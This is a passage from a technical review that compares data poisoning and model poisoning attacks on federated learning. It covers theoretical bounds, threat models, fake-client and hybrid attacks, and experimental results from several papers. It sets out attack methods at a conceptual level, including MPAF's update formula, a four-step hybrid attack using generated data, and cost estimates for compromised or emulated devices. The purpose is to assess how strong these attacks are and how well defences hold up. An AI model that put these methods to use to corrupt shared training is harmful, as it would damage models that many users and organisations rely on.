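Proofs about robust aggregation give two different answers, depending on which kind of error they measure.

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) measured how far the trained model's loss on the honest clients' data lies above the lowest possible loss. Let $f$ of $n$ clients be malicious, with $f$ less than half of $n$. Let $\zeta^2$ be an upper limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average, which makes it a measure of non-IID data. Let μ describe how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They proved that data poisoning alone can force an error of the order of

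$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

on any training method of the usual kind. They also proved that a method combining the trimmed mean with *momentum*, a running average of each client's past gradients, keeps the error to the same order against Byzantine clients. The freedom to send anything therefore gains the attacker at most a constant factor. The results cover smooth losses that satisfy a condition weaker than strong convexity, including some that are not convex.

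The reason is similar to the one for the 1/9 in the earlier example. A data poisoner can pass for an honest client with unusual data, and a server that can't tell the two apart must either follow the poisoner or ignore some honest clients. This choice alone causes the worst error, up to a constant factor. If all honest clients drew their data from the same distribution, ζ would be 0 and this error would disappear for both attacks.

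Boudou and colleagues studied *generalisation error* instead, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Earlier experiments had often found lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning, but the data poisoning attacks might have been badly designed, so they compared the best possible attacks of each kind. They asked how much the final model can change when a single training example from an honest participant changes, because a model that depends heavily on individual examples may do badly on new ones.

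Their proofs concern an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the gradients from the group of $n - f$ clients whose gradients vary least. Suppose there are nine clients, three of them malicious, and the model has one parameter and a loss that can only produce gradients between −1 and 1. Three honest clients send 1 and the other three honest clients send −1, so the variance of the six honest gradients is 1. If the malicious clients all send 2, they and the honest clients that sent 1 form a group with a variance of only 0.25. SMEA selects that group and gets an average of 1.5, which is larger than any gradient that data could produce.

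The malicious clients can also watch what the others send. Suppose one example held by one honest client changes, so that the client's gradient is slightly below 1. The malicious clients notice and send an enormous number instead. SMEA then discards their values and averages the six honest clients' gradients, which gives almost 0. With a learning rate of 1, changing that single example reduces the parameter's movement from 1.5 per step to almost 0.

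Data poisoners can't do either, because their gradients have to stay between −1 and 1 and they commit to a dataset before training starts. Boudou and colleagues proved that, for convex losses under these limits, changing one honest example can separate the two runs by only slightly more than 1 per step. The gap between the two attacks grows as the malicious share approaches half. With 50 malicious clients out of 102, the same formulas give 3.5 per step for the Byzantine attack and an upper limit of about 1.9 for data poisoning.

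In general, data poisoning adds instability in proportion to $f/(n-f)$, which always stays below 1. Byzantine clients can add at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

which keeps growing as $f$ approaches half of $n$. Boudou and colleagues then constructed data for which generalisation error is exactly proportional to instability, so the gap between the attacks carries over to performance on new data.

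The Byzantine result requires at least a third of the clients to be malicious, an important condition that the abstract omits. That is conceivable in a group of fifteen hospitals but hardly in a network of a million phones. Below a third, SMEA can't select the malicious clients without also including honest ones from both sides, which limits how far the malicious clients can pull the average. In simulations of the same artificial problem with 15 clients, the Byzantine attack still did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of malicious clients from one to seven. But Boudou and colleagues conjecture in an appendix that, below a third, the instability under Byzantine attack grows as $f/(n-2f)$ when clients use full gradient descent. That is less than twice $f/(n-f)$, so the gap would be only a constant factor.

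The two sets of proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In the 2024 analysis, clients draw fresh examples at every step, so no example is used often enough for the model to depend on it. Boudou and colleagues give each client a fixed dataset that it reuses, as a real phone or hospital would. They also assume one training step per round. They expect the result to extend to several steps but have not proved it.

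Data poisoning is the weaker attack in that, with the same clients and knowledge, it can never do more harm than model poisoning. Whether it does strictly less harm depends on the system. It can reach the same final model if losses are convex, data is unlimited and the server just adds up what it receives. It can also force the same order of error on the training objective against a well-chosen robust aggregation rule. Model poisoning is provably stronger, by a factor that grows with the malicious share, in the convex problems that Boudou and colleagues constructed for SMEA with at least a third of the clients malicious. There is no equivalence theorem for deep networks, and experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on whether training uses gradient descent or Adam.

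## What must each attacker control and know?

The comparison of strength assumed that both attackers controlled the same clients and had the same knowledge, but real attackers don't start out equal. Kairouz and colleagues suggest in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that far more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially in cross-device learning. A data poisoner might therefore compensate for having less control over each update by using more clients.

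### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Both attacks can serve the same goals, so their threat models differ in the attacker's access and knowledge.

On a phone, a model poisoner usually has to get past the operating system's protections to reach the training program, but a data poisoner does not have to.

The two attackers also see different amounts of the global model. Shejwalkar and colleagues call an attacker *nobox* if it sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions, and *whitebox* if it sees both whenever the server selects a client the attacker controls. Kairouz and colleagues add *stale whitebox* access, where the attacker has seen the model from an earlier round but not the current one. They consider it unusual in federated learning for an attacker to have no view of the model, because the server sends it to every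 participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this the most practical assumption, but they have a different attacker in mind. A client's software receives the parameters, but somebody who can only add mislabelled pictures to a phone's gallery never sees them. That person can't see the model's predictions by using the app either, because the app makes predictions with a different model from the one in training.

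An attacker that wants to hide among honest updates also has to know roughly what they look like. An attacker with *full* knowledge can read every client's data, while one with *partial* knowledge can read only the data on the clients it has compromised, which it uses as a sample of the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss full knowledge as impractical, but they assume that both attackers know the server's aggregation rule and that a model poisoner facing norm bounding knows the exact threshold. These assumptions favour the attacker, but a defence is of little use if it works only while its settings stay secret.

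An *offline* attacker acts once, before training starts, while an *online* attacker acts repeatedly and adapts. Kairouz and colleagues separate how often an attacker takes part from whether it can adapt, because a phone that the server selects only once has no later round in which to use what it learned.

Compromised clients may also collude. Those in the same round can coordinate their updates, and those from earlier rounds can pass on what they observed to clients in later rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that compromised clients share their data and updates.

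### Eight combinations, of which two survive

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attack is untargeted and that the attacker has partial knowledge of the data. Three choices with two options each remain, which makes eight threat models. Their text and table number these models differently, so it is safer to identify them by their descriptions.

| Attack | Sees the global model | Timing | Their verdict |
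|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | No | Once | Practical |
| Data poisoning | No | Repeated | Impractical: the attacker can't adapt its data to a model it can't see |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Once | Impractical: an attacker with this access would poison the model instead |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Repeated | Impractical, for the same reason |
| Model poisoning | No | Once | Impossible: control of the software brings sight of the model |
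| Model poisoning | No | Repeated | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Model poisoning | Yes | Once | Impractical: the attacker could do more harm by repeating the attack |
| Model poisoning | Yes | Repeated | Practical |

An attacker who can't see the model can still choose when to act. Tolpegin and colleagues found that label flipping did lasting damage only if malicious clients took part late in training, so such an attacker gains by corrupting fresh data towards the end. People produce new data on their phones every day, which gives the attacker an obvious way to poison data repeatedly.

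The conclusion about data poisoning by an attacker who can see the model assumes a cross-device system. In such a system, the server selects only some phones each round, so an attacker must compromise many phones to see the current model in most rounds. An attacker with that many phones would alter the updates directly. But in a group of hospitals, every member receives the model every round, and an employee might be able to read it and edit patient records without being able to change the training software. Bouaziz and colleagues studied roughly this attacker when they made images whose gradients imitate malicious ones.

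The restriction to untargeted attacks also matters, because backdoor attackers have less need to attack repeatedly. Model replacement can insert a backdoor in a single round.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a data poisoner could compromise up to about 0.1% of the clients in a real cross-device system, and a model poisoner up to about 0.01%. Earlier work on untargeted attacks usually assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised, in simulations with 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round.

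Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 0.1% of its clients would mean controlling a million phones, and 0.01% would mean 100,000. Several well-known attacks assume that the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which would be 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar (2023) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, that his earlier attacks assumed a share of malicious clients as high as 25% because most robust aggregation rules are claimed to withstand that many. A test at the claimed limit can refute the claim, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could mount such an attack.

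The main argument for the low figures is cost. An attacker could buy and unlock phones, rent an undetected network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app or software component. At about $25 a phone, buying enough to make up 0.01% of Gboard's clients would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker must then evade anti-malware services and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with this much control over people's phones could make more money from bank fraud, stolen passwords or ransomware.

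This is a good argument that 25% is absurd for Gboard, but it doesn't establish the limits of 0.1% and 0.01%. For those, Shejwalkar and colleagues cite two publications, which they describe as surveys, and a discussion among experts at a Google workshop in 2020; nobody counted compromised phones. One of the publications, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, says in its discussion of attacks only that data poisoners may be much more numerous, and gives no figure. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well, but they were also assessing the security of a method their employer uses. The dissertation repeats the limits two years later with the same support.

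The factor of ten between the two attacks is therefore also a judgement. If it is about right, extra clients alone may not make up for the data poisoner's weaker position, because data poisoning needed at least 20 times as many clients as model poisoning in the backdoor experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

The low figures also change what "repeated" and "full sight" mean. Suppose the server selects 50 clients a round for 500 rounds, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did on FEMNIST. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one is

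$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

so the attacker sees the model and acts in about two or three rounds out of 500. To take part in half of the rounds, it would need about 1.4% of all clients. With 5,000 clients a round, near the upper end of real systems, 0.01% would be enough to appear in 39% of them. The "repeated" model poisoner with full sight of the model is, at the share considered feasible, often an occasional visitor who sees an out-of-date model in between.

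### Fake clients

Both limits apply to attackers that take over genuine clients. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, proposed creating fake clients instead. An attacker can use free emulators to run several simulated Android phones on an ordinary computer, with complete control over each one. The attacker doesn't have to buy phones or evade anti-malware software on someone else's.

A fake client has no genuine data, so it can't estimate what honest updates look like. Cao and Gong assume that it also doesn't know the aggregation rule or the server's learning rate, and sees only the global models that the server sends it. They considered two simple attacks under these conditions. In one, the fake clients send large random noise. In the other, they reverse and enlarge the last round's change in the global model and send that as their update. Neither did much harm against a robust rule such as the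 trimmed mean, probably because the effects of the fake updates cancelled out over many rounds.

Their own attack, MPAF, keeps a fixed destination. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$ with the same structure as the global model, for example one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and λ is a large number. Take a model with a single parameter, with $w' = 0$ and λ = 10. If the global model is at 5, a fake client sends −50, and if the attack has dragged it down to 1, the client sends −10. The push always points to the same place and gets stronger whenever honest training pulls the model away. On Purchase, adding 10% fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%.

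MPAF still fits the eight-combination scheme as repeated model poisoning with sight of the model. But the 0.01% limit came from the difficulty of breaking into phones, which MPAF doesn't do. Data poisoning was supposed to involve more clients than model poisoning, but the reverse could even be true, since it may be easier to enrol a thousand emulated phones than to corrupt the data on a thousand real ones.

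Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients by assuming that real systems are protected against *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker poses as many participants. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it adopts federated learning, and they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The figure supports their assumption by showing that a company can find fake accounts in enormous numbers, but it also counts against it by showing that people keep making them.

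The number of fake clients an attacker needs depends on the size of the service. To add one fake client for every ten genuine ones, an attacker would need 100 million against Gboard but only 1,000 against an app with 10,000 users. A small app is also less likely to check that each client is a real device.

Cao and Gong also dispute the reassuring conclusion for compromised clients. They argue that security should be judged by the worst case, in which the server selects a compromised client near the end of training and honest clients have no time to repair the damage. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 selected, the chance that the final round includes a compromised client is again about 0.5%. The objection is correct in principle, but a company that tests its model before release could notice a sudden collapse and go back to the previous round's version.

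### Mixing fake and compromised clients

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe two lines of research on untargeted attacks, one assuming that under 1% of clients are compromised and the other that over 10% are fake. They assign the compromised clients to well-protected services such as Gboard and Siri, and the fake clients to applications built on less secure third-party software. They say that earlier work has thoroughly discussed why attackers can't enrol large numbers of fake clients in Gboard or Siri, but they cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, who assumed this protection without testing it.

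Their *hybrid* attacker breaks into a few genuine clients to get data, then uses it to equip many fake ones. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies the data from the compromised clients.
2. It trains a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on the copied images, one class at a time, and generates new ones.
3. It divides the generated images among the fake clients. In each round it trains 25 of them honestly on these images, which gives it an estimate of what honest updates look like.
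4. It starts from the average of those updates and adds the largest harmful change that the aggregation rule will let through. All the malicious clients that the server selects send the result.

An attacker that can find suitable public data can skip the break-in altogether.

Mozaffari and colleagues also compared costs. They assumed that a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera, costs $1 and that only 1% of such devices run the target application. An attacker that uses only genuine clients must buy 100 devices to get one. A hybrid attacker can install the application on the other 99 and give them generated data. The table shows the results on CIFAR10, where 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The results are for about 1,000 genuine clients, median aggregation and a malicious share of 20%.

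| Attacker | Clients with genuine data | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Data from one client was nearly as useful as data from 200. That client had no pictures from three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane, which the generator reproduced with added noise. However, the stolen data may not fully explain the advantage over purely fake clients, because those clients used MPAF while the others used a stronger attack tailored to the aggregation rule.

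The dollar figures are less informative because they leave out the cost of engineering and of evading detection, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the main expense. The ranking also depends on the assumption that 1% of devices run the application. If all of them did, 200 compromised clients would cost $200, less than the figure in any other row.

In older threat models, an attacker learned about honest data in proportion to the number of genuine clients it controlled. The hybrid attacker weakens this link by learning from a handful of genuine devices and using fake clients to increase its share of the total. Against a service with a billion users, a handful of devices might still provide enough knowledge, but the attacker would need 250 million fake clients to make up 20% of all clients.

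### Malware that works alone

Most attacks that hide among honest updates require the compromised clients to share information and agree on what to send. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan argue that this is unrealistic on a large scale. If 20% of a million clients were malicious, an attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 devices that join and leave unpredictably. Firewalls may detect the traffic, and losing the server that issues the commands could end the attack.

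One proposed attack is *non-collusive*. Each compromised client computes an honest update from its own data and adds a fixed harmful direction, multiplied by a scale it estimates from the global models it has received so far. The client does not know the aggregation rule or any other client's update. According to the paper's abstract, the attack gets past eight defences on six datasets and does more harm than six earlier attacks.

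Attackers are usually weaker when they don't collude. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* attributes this to differences in their objectives or strategies.

The explanation in that 2024 survey doesn't fit malware, because every infected device runs the same program with the same goal and can carry the same harmful direction from the start. Mouri and colleagues' definition allows this. It rules out sharing information during the attack but not planning beforehand, so most of the coordination remains.

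The attack estimates its scale from a sequence of global models, but a phone in a large cross-device system may receive only one. Malware that takes no instructions is also hard to update when the app changes, a problem that Shejwalkar and colleagues stressed. Letting the malware work alone makes the attack easier to run, but the attacker still has to infect every device.

Coordination within a round hardly matters at feasible shares of compromised clients, because the server rarely selects two of them together. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server selects 50 per round, this happens in only about one round in 80,000. Collusion would be useful mainly for pooling data and passing on the latest global model.

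### Insiders and member organisations

An insider may not have to break into anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at the company behind an app could plausibly reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but they set this case aside because that person could probably control the server too, and work on poisoning normally assumes an honest server. This reasoning may not apply to a supplier whose software component is built into the app, since the supplier might be able to change the training program on every phone without any access to the server.

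The same problem is worse in cross-silo learning. If one hospital in ten is dishonest, the attacker controls 10% of the participants, a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible for model poisoning on phones. That hospital also receives the global model in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in this setting. Banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and an outsider would have to stay inside their systems throughout training. Large data breaches don't show that this is easy, since a thief can copy records and leave at once, without changing how the systems work. Mouri and colleagues likewise rule out collusion between organisations, because it would require breaking into several secure networks.

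These arguments are convincing about outsiders but weaker about a member that cheats, because it runs its own software and needs no accomplice. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves describe federated learning as a way for mutually untrusted parties, such as competing banks, to train a model together. A contract can deter such a bank from cheating only if the others could find out.

For data poisoning, they assume that the organisations are honest but that some of their customers or patients supply bad data. In one example, there are 50 organisations with up to 50 users each, and 50 malicious users either spread out, one to each organisation, or all join the same one. Even if they all join the same one, the other 49 organisations outweigh it. A consortium of five or ten organisations would have much less protection.

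Neither side of this argument cites a documented case of poisoning in a deployed federated system. The closest is a hypothetical scenario by Mouri and colleagues in which malware spreads through malicious apps, detects that a phone takes part in Gboard's training and alters its updates. They compare it to real malware such as Triada, which took control of Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, but only as examples of stealthy tampering with devices, not of attacks on federated learning. The lack of cases fits the view that such attacks aren't worthwhile. It could also mean that operators mistook the damage from small untargeted attacks for the limits of their models.

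## How much damage has each attack done in experiments?

The evidence on damage comes from simulations, because no attack on a deployed system has been documented. In most simulations that test both attacks on the same system, model poisoning does more harm. But researchers seldom design the two attacks with equal care. They tend to tailor model poisoning to the system being tested and use flipped labels or copied pictures for data poisoning.

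### One mislabelled picture

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, by Bhagoji and colleagues, compares a model poisoner and a data poisoner who had the same position and both tried to get one picture misclassified. The model poisoner succeeded within a few rounds by sending boosted updates, but the data poisoner failed with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture, even when it varied the copies by adding a little random noise to each pixel.

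A thousand copies is far more than the 50 or so poisoned examples that were enough to cause this kind of error in earlier work on centralised training. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how uneven data affects federated learning, still gives dilution during aggregation as the reason dirty-label poisoning can fail.

The data poisoner could have mounted a stronger attack, however. The 60,000 training pictures were divided among ten clients, so each client held about 6,000. The copies therefore made up only a seventh of the malicious client's data, and most of its training used correctly labelled pictures. The model poisoner trained on the target picture alone. A data poisoner could get close to that by deleting the correctly labelled pictures, but Bhagoji and colleagues describe only tests that added copies to them.

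This might matter most against the median, where the model poisoner did not need to boost its update. An unmodified program trained only on the mislabelled picture might have sent nearly the same update.

### Lower accuracy or a backdoor?

Fang and colleagues compared their optimised updates with label flipping, using both to lower overall accuracy. *XFED* cites their work, among others, for the claim that data poisoning hardly lowers the global model's accuracy. But the label flipper changed its labels once, before training, by a fixed rule, while the model poisoner computed new updates every round and fitted them to the server's aggregation rule. Some of the gap in damage must come from that tailoring, not only from poisoning updates instead of data.

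*Attack of the Tails* (2020), by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, tested three ways to insert the same backdoor on inputs unlike the ordinary training data: poisoned data alone, updates kept within a limit, and model replacement. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite it as showing that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even when the server uses state-of-the-art defences. But they report that in their own experiments, label flipping aimed at reducing overall accuracy had no effect even on an unprotected server. Honest clients do little to correct a backdoor on rare inputs, so the data poisoner's disadvantage is likely to be smallest for such backdoors and largest for untargeted attacks.

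Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, compared backdoor attacks that used the same amount of poisoned data but differed in when the client trained on it. The poisoned examples were either spread evenly over ten local batches or concentrated in the first, middle or last five. On non-IID data, the backdoor was considerably more successful when the poisoned examples came at the end of local training. A data poisoner normally can't choose the order in which the program reads its examples, so this gain requires control of the training software, but it doesn't require boosting the update or fabricating its values.

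They also found that the mix of classes on the malicious clients often mattered more than the number of those clients or the amount of poisoned data. Attack success became less predictable as client data became more uneven. An attack tested on only one division of the data among clients can therefore look strong because that division happened to favor it. Half of the clients in a round were malicious in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about what helps a backdoor than about what a real attacker could achieve.

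### A test with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared untargeted versions of the two attacks at a scale closer to cross-device learning. They divided FEMNIST among 34,000 clients, Purchase among 5,000 and CIFAR10 among 1,000, all with non-IID data. The data poisoner controlled 0.1% of clients and the model poisoner 0.01%, the limits they consider realistic. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging reported in their introduction.

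| Dataset | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On these figures, model poisoning did more harm than data poisoning while using a tenth as many clients. It reduced accuracy five times as much on FEMNIST and about two and a half times as much on CIFAR10. On Purchase, model poisoning reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points, while data poisoning reduced it hardly at all.

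The same paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, where model poisoning lowers accuracy by about 2 points and data poisoning by about 5, which reverses the ranking. The reported accuracy without an attack also varies between passages. For FEMNIST it is 83.4%, 82.3% or 82.4%. For Purchase it is 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the appendix, a 4.2-point difference that is larger than any data poisoning loss in the table.

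Other passages support the introduction's ranking. In the main tests on FEMNIST, each data poisoner had 20,000 flipped examples, roughly 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client had. Yet in a separate test of dataset size on FEMNIST, with up to 1% of clients compromised, Shejwalkar and colleagues call the harm negligible when poisoners have 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client. That result is hard to reconcile with a loss of 2 points, and even harder to reconcile with a loss of 5.

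They also compared the attacks with the same share of clients compromised, 1%, on CIFAR10 and on a version of FEMNIST with larger client datasets. Data poisoning had almost no effect on plain averaging, but model poisoning remained very effective. So model poisoning was probably more damaging, but the size of the FEMNIST gap is unreliable.

### Scoring a run by its best round

Another problem with the model poisoning figures is that the outcome of a run depends on when the server first selects a compromised client. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker multiplied its update by a constant such as $10^{20}$. Shejwalkar and colleagues say one such update is enough to ruin the global model and prevent any further learning.

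On FEMNIST, 0.01% of 34,000 clients is three or four. With 50 clients in a round, the chance of selecting at least one of them is about 0.5%. Over 500 rounds the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50 \times 500} \approx 92\%$$

About 92% of runs should therefore include the ruinous update, and most of them should end with a useless model. But the reported loss is only 10 points, or 2, because Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by the model's highest accuracy in any round. Suppose the model reaches 80% by round 200, the server then selects a compromised client, and accuracy falls to about 2%, roughly what guessing among 62 characters would achieve. The run still scores 80%, even though accuracy stays at about 2% for 300 rounds.

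The score reflects how far training had progressed before the first hit. The average wait for a hit is 200 rounds, but in about 22% of runs it comes within the first 50, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different losses. Chance might explain why the paper reports both 2 and 10 points for model poisoning on FEMNIST, although it's a less natural explanation for the change in the data poisoning figure.

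Scoring a run by its highest accuracy can be defended if the company tests every version of its model, because it can then release the best one. A collapse to 2% accuracy would also be hard to miss. But the company would have to repeat this testing each time it resumed training, and the paper says that plain averaging under attack "converges with high accuracy", which doesn't fit a run that ends in a useless model.

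Scoring by the best round hides much less of the damage from data poisoning than from model poisoning. With 0.1% of clients compromised, a FEMNIST round includes a data poisoner about 5% of the time, or in 24 rounds out of 500. Those rounds usually have only one poisoned update among 50, and the honest clients have about 20 rounds to repair the damage before the next poisoned update. The best and last rounds are therefore likely to be similar. If anything, this scoring understates the gap between the two attacks.

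Plain averaging also appears safe partly because few clients take part in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that selecting more clients made no noticeable difference to most attacks but strengthened model poisoning under plain averaging. With 5,000 clients a round, each round has a 39% chance of including a compromised client. The first one would therefore be selected after two or three rounds on average, when the model would have learned almost nothing.

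### A tenth of a client

In the CIFAR10 experiments, which have 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, and in the Purchase experiments it is half a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain how they simulated either fraction.

Each selected client may have had a 0.01% chance of being malicious. If so, on CIFAR10, with 25 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, malicious clients would be selected an average of 2.5 times per run, and 92% of runs would include at least one. The figures for FEMNIST would be the same. On Purchase, malicious clients would be selected an average of 1.25 times per run, and 71% of runs would include at least one.

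They may instead have compromised one whole client, which on CIFAR10 is 0.1% rather than 0.01%. The server would then select that client once every 40 rounds on average. A model trained for only about 40 of the planned 1,000 rounds is unlikely to have reached the reported 82.9%, so the first explanation is more plausible. But without a description of the procedure, the CIFAR10 and Purchase figures only weakly support any precise ratio between the attacks.

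### Robust rules and a cap on data

The gap between the two attacks nearly disappears when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets at the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The loss usually stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were compromised.

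The same paper also tested whether small shifts would add up over 5,000 rounds of training, with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

These results are compatible with the far greater damage seen in simulations where 20% of clients are malicious. When 1% of clients are compromised and 50 are selected per round, a round includes an average of 0.5 malicious clients and rarely more than one or two. The server in these tests also had an advantage, because the trimmed mean was set to the true number of malicious clients.

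Data poisoning did somewhat more harm when attackers had more examples with flipped labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoned datasets 1 to 10,000 times the size of the average honest client's, but they consider anything above 100 times unrealistic. On FEMNIST, training on 20,000 examples takes 10,000 steps, which a phone would struggle to finish within a round. At up to 100 times the average, data poisoning did negligible harm under every robust aggregation rule. They therefore recommend that operators cap the number of examples each client may use.

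Capping the number of examples each device trains on is a suitable defense against data poisoning because the attacker doesn't change the training program. The server can't count the examples on a phone, but it can send out a program that reads only the first few hundred. A model poisoner can remove that limit, and doesn't need many examples anyway.

It isn't clear how much the cap would add to the reported robustness. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that on FEMNIST and CIFAR10, even 1,000 times the honest average did negligible harm under plain averaging when no more than 1% of clients were compromised. A cap at 100 times would therefore have prevented almost no harm in those experiments, though it would do more if a larger share of clients were compromised.

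However, their experiments may understate how much a cap would help in other systems. In these experiments, the server doesn't know how many examples each client has, so it can't weight updates by dataset size. Where the server does weight them, extra examples also give a client more influence, as in the round with ten clients.

### Hospitals and banks

For cross-silo learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning because they had ruled out model poisoning as impractical. They assumed that a small share of the organisations' customers or patients supplied data with flipped labels. The loss of accuracy was negligible even under plain averaging, whether the malicious people were spread over all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

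They explain the first case by saying that many honest people in each organisation outweigh a few malicious ones. This explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't follow from their own illustration, in which each of 50 organisations has up to 50 users and one of them is malicious. They let each malicious user supply 100 times the average amount of data. If that means 100 times what an ordinary user supplies, the malicious user in an organisation of 50 provides 100 units and the other 49 users provide 49, so about two thirds of the organisation's data carries false labels. The experiments may have used smaller shares of malicious users, or a different average.

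If all the malicious users join one organisation, the protection that the other 49 organisations provide depends on the server not weighting updates by dataset size. The experiments don't test an organisation that alters its own update, so they can't show which attack is worse in this setting.

### Recent tests

Much recent work cites earlier findings on the gap instead of measuring it again. *XFED* (2026) tests only model poisoning and relies on older studies for its claims about data poisoning. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a thesis that examines both attacks on search rankings, also cites earlier work for the claim that model poisoning is the most successful kind of untargeted attack.

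In *XFED*, Mouri and colleagues improve the scoring by averaging accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so a model that collapses late gets a low score. With 20% of clients malicious on MNIST, their attack lowered accuracy by 81.4 points under plain averaging, 15.2 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under Multi-Krum. The losses under the robust rules are much larger than those Shejwalkar and colleagues found, but the share of malicious clients is also at least 20 times as high.

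Other recent work includes both data poisoning and model poisoning but doesn't measure their damage in a comparable way. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, supports targeted and untargeted label flipping but uses the targeted version. It therefore reports a success rate for label flipping, which can't be compared with the accuracy lost to an untargeted model poisoning attack.

*FLAegis* (2025), which proposes a defence, tests label flipping alongside several untargeted model poisoning attacks. In one of these, Mimic, every malicious client resends the update of a single honest client whose updates vary widely. This counts as model poisoning because the malicious clients choose what to send, but the update itself comes from honest training on honest data. Any harm from Mimic is therefore little evidence of how much attackers gain from being able to send an update that no data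 could produce.

The experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues remains the most closely matched comparison of the two attackers, and the difference in damage depended on the training method.

### When clients add noise for privacy

Some systems require each client to add random noise to its update before sending it. Under *local differential privacy*, replacing one training example changes the probability of any particular message by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. A data poisoner runs the official program and so adds the noise, whereas a model poisoner can skip it.

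*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malicious clients gain by skipping the noise that local differential privacy requires. It had no data poisoning baseline, so it doesn't measure the whole gap between data poisoning and model poisoning. Two of the 20 clients were malicious, the data was close to IID, and the server took a plain average of the clients' updates.

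One attack reverses the training objective, so that the client learns to make errors. The other also scales the result so that averaging produces a bad target model. When two of 20 clients are malicious, each malicious client sends ten times the target minus nine times an estimate of the honest update.

The table shows error rates under two privacy schemes. LDPSGD limits the gradient from each example and adds noise during training. LDP-FL trains normally and then randomly replaces each parameter with one of two permitted values. The CIFAR10 figures are for ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested.

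| Scheme and dataset | No attack | Reversed, noise kept | Reversed, noise skipped | Scaled, noise kept | Scaled, noise skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 22.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDPSGD, CIFAR10 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDP-FL, MNIST | 11.3% | 64.1% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| LDP-FL, Fashion-MNIST | 18.9% | 48.3% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
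| LDP-FL, CIFAR10 | 21.7% | 53.5% | 51.9% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

Scaling the update raised the error more consistently than skipping the noise did. An attacker that scaled its update brought the error close to the 90% expected from guessing, whether or not it added the noise. The attack in the first attack column is the closest to data poisoning, because the client neither scales its update nor skips the privacy step. It still isn't data poisoning, because the client reverses its gradients, which false labels can't do exactly in a deep network.

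LDP-FL makes it possible to calculate what skipping the randomisation is worth. Suppose a parameter lies between $c - r$ and $c + r$. The two permitted values are

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

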